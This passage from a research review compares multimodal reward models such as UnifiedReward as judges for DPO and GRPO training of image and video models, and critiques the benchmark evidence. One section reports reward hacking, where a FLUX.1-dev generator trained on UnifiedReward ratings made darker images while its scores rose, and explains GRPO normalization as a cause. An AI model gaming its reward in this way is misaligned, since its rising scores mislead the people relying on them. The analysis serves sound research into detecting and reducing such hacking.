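For answers about images, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B twice on the same questions, once on pairs chosen by UnifiedReward and once on pairs chosen by LLaVA-Critic, which judges only written answers. For answers about videos, they trained LLaVA-Video-7B once on pairs chosen by UnifiedReward and once on the existing ShareGPTVideo pairs that ChatGPT had labeled. The table shows some of the results.

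| Test | Grading | Before | Single-task source of pairs | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVABench (images) | AI model | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| LLaVABench-Wilder (images) | AI model | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| MMBench (images) | Fixed answers | 80.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| MathVista (images) | Fixed answers | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| TextVQA (images) | Fixed answers | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| MSRVTT (video) | AI model | 52.8 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
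| TGIF (video) | AI model | 51.9 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| MLVU (video) | Fixed answers | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Video-MME (video) | Fixed answers | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |

On LLaVABench, an AI model grades each answer relative to a reference answer, so scores can exceed 100. UnifiedReward raised the score by 11.1 points, but LLaVA-Critic alone raised it by 10.0. The paper's text reports a 3.4-point lead for UnifiedReward on this test, but that is its lead on LLaVABench-Wilder.

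On MSRVTT, training on UnifiedReward's pairs raised accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 4.0 for ChatGPT's pairs. The reward model may not explain all of the difference. UnifiedReward's pairs contained new answers from LLaVA-Video, the model being trained, while ChatGPT's pairs used ShareGPTVideo answers from an older model. Training a model on its own answers can correct mistakes it actually makes.

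Scores rose a lot when an AI model graded open-ended answers and barely changed when the test had fixed answers. The score on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test, rose by 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues note that their training data included no multiple-choice questions and count the unchanged scores as a sign of robustness. The pattern could also mean that training changed how the models word their answers more than how well they understand video. On MSRVTT, GPT-3.5 is given the question and decides whether the model's answer matches the correct one. A clearer or fuller answer could pass more often even if the model understood the video no better.

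### Pictures and videos

For image generation, Wang and colleagues trained SDXL-Turbo on 14,000 pairs chosen by UnifiedReward and, separately, on the roughly 851,000 human choices in Pick-a-Pic. ImageReward's average score for the generator's pictures rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with the human choices and to 1.05 with UnifiedReward's pairs. PickScore and HPSv2 ranked the three versions in the same order. As with video answers, UnifiedReward's pairs had the advantage of coming from the generator being trained, while the Pick-a-Pic pictures came from other generators.

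The gain for video was smaller. T2V-Turbo's total score on VBench, an automatic test of generated videos, rose from 80.95 to 82.10. Training on the VideoDPO pairs instead raised it to 81.80. UnifiedReward had been trained on those pairs, so the two sources of preferences were not independent.

Wang and colleagues also trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using UnifiedReward's ratings as the reward. Its ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.38, and a separate measure of beauty rose from 6.13 to 6.31. CLIP's measure of how well pictures fit their prompts barely changed, from 34.40 to 34.43, whereas training with HPSv2 or PickScore lowered it by about a point.

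### A unified reward against an image-only reward

These results do not show what the understanding data contributed. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained another reward model on generated images alone, with a matched training budget, and used it in place of UnifiedReward to choose DPO pairs for SDXL. They also tried using GPT-4o as the judge and leaving out parts of the selection procedure. Higher is better in every column.

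| Source of the DPO pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL before training) | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 59.12 | 32.98 | 0.92 |
| Image-only reward model | 66.12 | 33.46 | 1.04 |
| UnifiedReward | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |
| UnifiedReward, comparisons only | 62.94 | 33.14 | 1.01 |
| UnifiedReward, ratings only | 60.89 | 32.56 | 0.94 |
| Random pairs | 58.32 | 31.49 | 0.75 |

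The unified reward model produced the largest improvement on all three measures. The image-only model produced about four-fifths as much improvement by PickScore and ImageReward, and a little under half as much by HPSv2. The selection procedure mattered more than the choice between the two reward models, since UnifiedReward with comparisons alone did worse than the image-only model with the full procedure.

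This is the most relevant experiment on whether training with a unified judge produces better generators, but it is weak evidence because other reward models, rather than people, scored the pictures. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on human choices between generated pictures, as were both competing reward models. A higher score may mean people would like the pictures more, or only that UnifiedReward's judgments are closer to those of the three scorers. The paper gives one result for each version, so chance in training could also explain part of the difference.

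The three scorers are also poor at judging where objects are placed, which is what understanding data would be most likely to improve. When Su and colleagues tested them on captions that differed only in position, all three performed at about chance. If UnifiedReward had taught SDXL to put objects on the correct side, the scores would hardly change. The same problem affects GPT-4o's low result, because GPT-4o may have chosen pictures for qualities the scorers don't measure. A much better test would be to have people compare pictures from the two versions of SDXL without knowing which version made each one.

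### Reward hacking with UnifiedReward

A model can learn to raise its reward without getting better at the task, a problem called reward hacking. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) name fragile reward design as one of three main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on diffusion models in practice.

An image generator can also learn to exploit UnifiedReward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's ratings and found that the pictures became unnaturally dark while the ratings kept rising. With HPSv2 as the reward, the colors became badly oversaturated around step 160.

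Other reward models did not detect the darkening. ImageReward, PickScore and the beauty measure all rated the UnifiedReward-trained generator higher than the original. Its ImageReward and beauty scores, 1.38 and 6.31, exactly match those the UnifiedReward paper reports for its GRPO experiment, so the two papers probably describe the same training run, which the UnifiedReward paper presents as a success and the other paper presents as reward hacking.

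### How normalization inflates small differences

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO turns scores into advantages. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, a tiny difference becomes a large advantage if all the scores are close together. In their example, HPSv2 scored four pictures of a porcelain fox racing a terracotta rabbit on the Great Wall. The scores had an average of 0.3494 and a standard deviation of 0.0026. The lowest-scoring picture therefore had an advantage of

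$$\frac{0.3457 - 0.3494}{0.0026} \approx -1.4$$

The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.0073, but their advantages differed by about 2.8. Even if the difference in scores came from noise or a slight bias toward strong colors, GRPO would train the model as though one picture were much better than the other.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates (the share of its comparisons that each picture wins), as does the later training with UnifiedReward-Flex. Pref-GRPO uses UnifiedReward-Think as the pairwise judge. Its experiments use the original UnifiedReward only to provide ratings for comparison.

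Win rates are spread more widely than scores, but GRPO normalizes both. The table's last two columns show what would happen if the pairwise judge ranked the four pictures in the same order as HPSv2.

| Picture | HPSv2 score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.3530 | +1.39 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.3496 | +0.07 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
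| 4 | 0.3494 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.45 |

The advantages of the best and worst pictures barely change, but those of pictures 3 and 4, whose scores differ by only 0.0002, end up much further apart. Wider spacing therefore can't be the whole reason win rates help.

Win rates limit how large an advantage one picture can have. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven similar ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates and a consistent ranking, the maximum is 1.53, however far ahead the picture is. This could reduce the influence of an occasional dark picture that the reward model greatly overrates. A direct comparison may also be more accurate than the difference between two separate ratings.

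The researchers also converted the original UnifiedReward's ratings into win rates, to separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the pictures on UniGenBench, which the same paper introduced.

| FLUX.1-dev trained with | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward's ratings | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
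| Win rates from UnifiedReward's ratings | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

The paper reports that converting the ratings to win rates greatly reduced the darkening, which supports the idea that GRPO's use of the scores was partly to blame. But the conversion added less than a point on both UniGenBench and GenEval. Switching to UnifiedReward-Think added another 5.1 points on UniGenBench and 2.4 on GenEval, so most of the measured improvement came from changing the judge. Both judges had learned generation and understanding together, and the researchers did not try a pairwise judge trained only on pictures. The results therefore support using direct comparisons over ratings, but they don't show that understanding data improves a judge of pictures.

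Pref-GRPO also tolerated some wrong verdicts. Its UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 when the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random. But random errors are easier to tolerate than a consistent preference because they don't push the generator in any one direction. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

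### Models that both generate and understand

A unified reward model seems most useful for training a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. The reward model could score both kinds of output, using some of the same visual knowledge for each. Three projects used GRPO to train models that do both tasks, but none used a single learned reward model for both.

Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, introduced CoRL, which adds together separate rewards for the two tasks. Each training example has a real photo, a caption and a question with a known answer. The model makes a picture from the caption and answers the question about the photo. The total reward is

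$$R = R_{\text{cycle}} + R_{\text{match}} + 0.8\,(R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}})$$

$R_{\text{cycle}}$ is higher when the generated picture resembles the real photo and when a captioning model's description of it agrees with the original caption. $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how closely the model's internal representations of the picture and the caption correspond. The last two rewards depend on whether the written answer is correct and in the right format. Because the correct answer is already known, a simple check is enough and the understanding task doesn't need a reward model.

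Adding the rewards gives the picture and the answer the same advantage, even when one is good and the other is bad. Suppose one attempt has a good picture worth 1.2 and a wrong answer in the right format, for a total of 2.0. Another has a poor picture worth 0.6 and a correct answer, for a total of 2.2. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would make the poor picture more likely. Over many examples, these errors should mostly cancel out, but they add noise to training.

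CoRL trains a model on generation and understanding together, then refines each separately. It raised the scores of Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that can do both, from 73.0 to 77.3 on GenEval and from 5.9 to 21.1 on WeMath, a test of visual mathematics. In a pilot experiment, training on one task alone sometimes weakened the other, and training on both together worked better than alternating between them or merging two separately trained models.

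Jiang and colleagues also compared full CoRL with reinforcement learning on a single task. Training only on generation gave 75.1 on GenEval, and training only on multiple-choice understanding gave 15.8 on WeMath. CoRL's higher scores suggest that the tasks helped each other, but CoRL also trained for an extra stage on 22,000 more examples. Giving the single-task versions an extra stage on their own task would show how much of CoRL's lead came from combining the tasks.

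### Using a model's own understanding as the reward

Models of this kind often recognize details in pictures that they can't reliably draw. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, used this gap to train X-Omni without any outside judge. In their method, GvU, the model makes a picture from a prompt, then looks at the picture and calculates how probable the words of the prompt are as a description of it. For a prompt $T$ with $L$ tokens and a picture $I$, the reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

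$$R(T, I) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(T_j \mid I, T_1, \dots, T_{j-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

For the prompt "three red apples", suppose the three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 given a correct picture. The reward is the cube root of their product, 0.08, or about 0.43. If a picture with only two apples lowers the probability of "three" to 0.05, the reward falls to about 0.27. GRPO compares pictures made from the same prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the prompt is common or strange. The reward measures whether the picture fits the words and has no separate term for beauty.

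GvU raised X-Omni's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.81. On GenEval++, which has more objects and harder spatial instructions, the score rose from 0.282 to 0.404. A version of X-Omni with slightly better understanding but much worse generation improved more, from 0.21 to about 0.50 on GenEval. The larger gap between the two abilities gave the model more to learn from itself. But the method can't correct mistakes that the model's own understanding can't detect.

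Understanding clearly helped to train generation here, but there is little sign that better generation improved understanding. The score on MMT-Bench, a broad test of visual understanding, rose from 49.76 to 49.92. Scores on five of six other understanding tests fell slightly, including DocVQA (89.1 to 88.4) and SEED (74.5 to 73.9). Pan and colleagues highlight gains on five detailed parts of MMT-Bench, such as a rise from 45.57 to 50.63 on visual illusions, which would match four more correct answers out of 79. Since the overall score barely changed, other parts must have stayed level or declined.

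### Replacing one score with many questions

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested UnifiedReward in *AlphaGRPO* but preferred a different reward. They argue that training a VLM on human preferences makes it worse at judging varied pictures, so they use a general VLM without such training. A language model first breaks the request into simple questions. For "A blue ship moves through the sky", these include whether there is a ship, whether it is blue and whether it is moving through the sky. Other questions check quality, such as whether the ship has a plausible shape.

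Qwen3-VL-30B answers each question about the picture, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If $\bar{v}_{\text{sem}}$ is the average score on content and $\bar{v}_{\text{qua}}$ the average on quality, the reward is

$$R = \sqrt{\bar{v}_{\text{sem}} \cdot \bar{v}_{\text{qua}}}$$

A picture that scores 0.9 for content and 0.4 for quality gets 0.6 overall, slightly less than the plain average of 0.65, so a high score on one compensates less for a low score on the other.

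Specific questions can reveal errors that a general rating misses. The researchers made two pictures meant to show a tree partly hiding a bench, but only one did. Qwen3-VL gave both pictures 0.848 when asked for an overall rating. When asked whether the tree partly hid the bench, it gave the correct picture 0.914 and the wrong one 0.592. Broader questions worked less well in training. When the researchers merged each list of questions into ten or fewer, training lowered the model's GenEval score to 81.1.

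The table compares rewards for training BAGEL, another model that can both generate and understand. TIIF tests short and long prompts separately. "Overall rating" means that the same Qwen3-VL model gave each picture a single score.

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL before training) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
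| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Overall rating | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Separate questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

UnifiedReward gave the best result on short prompts but slightly lowered the other two scores. Only the separate questions improved all three scores. UnifiedReward did only 0.2 to 0.7 points better than HPSv3, which judges only images. The two reward models also differ in their base models and training data, so this comparison is no clearer a test of unification than the SDXL experiment.

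AlphaGRPO's default training also uses BAGEL's understanding. The model makes a picture, writes down what is wrong with it and makes a corrected version, and GRPO rewards the final picture. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, people preferred the trained model's pictures 40.5% of the time and the original's 30.5%, with ties on the rest. This 20-prompt lead could be due to chance.

This training also improved image editing, although it included no editing tasks. BAGEL's overall score on GEdit-Bench, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 6.52 to 7.08. Training on ordinary image generation raised it only to 6.85, probably because correcting a flawed picture is closer to editing than generating a new one is.

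BAGEL may also have become better at finding its own mistakes, though the evidence is indirect. A round of self-correction raised its GenEval score by 2.3 points before training and by 4.0 points after. The larger gain could mean that the trained model found more errors or that it became better at fixing the ones it found. Huang and colleagues report their main results on generation and editing, which can't separate these two explanations. Asking BAGEL questions about pictures it did not make, both before and after training, would show whether its understanding had improved.
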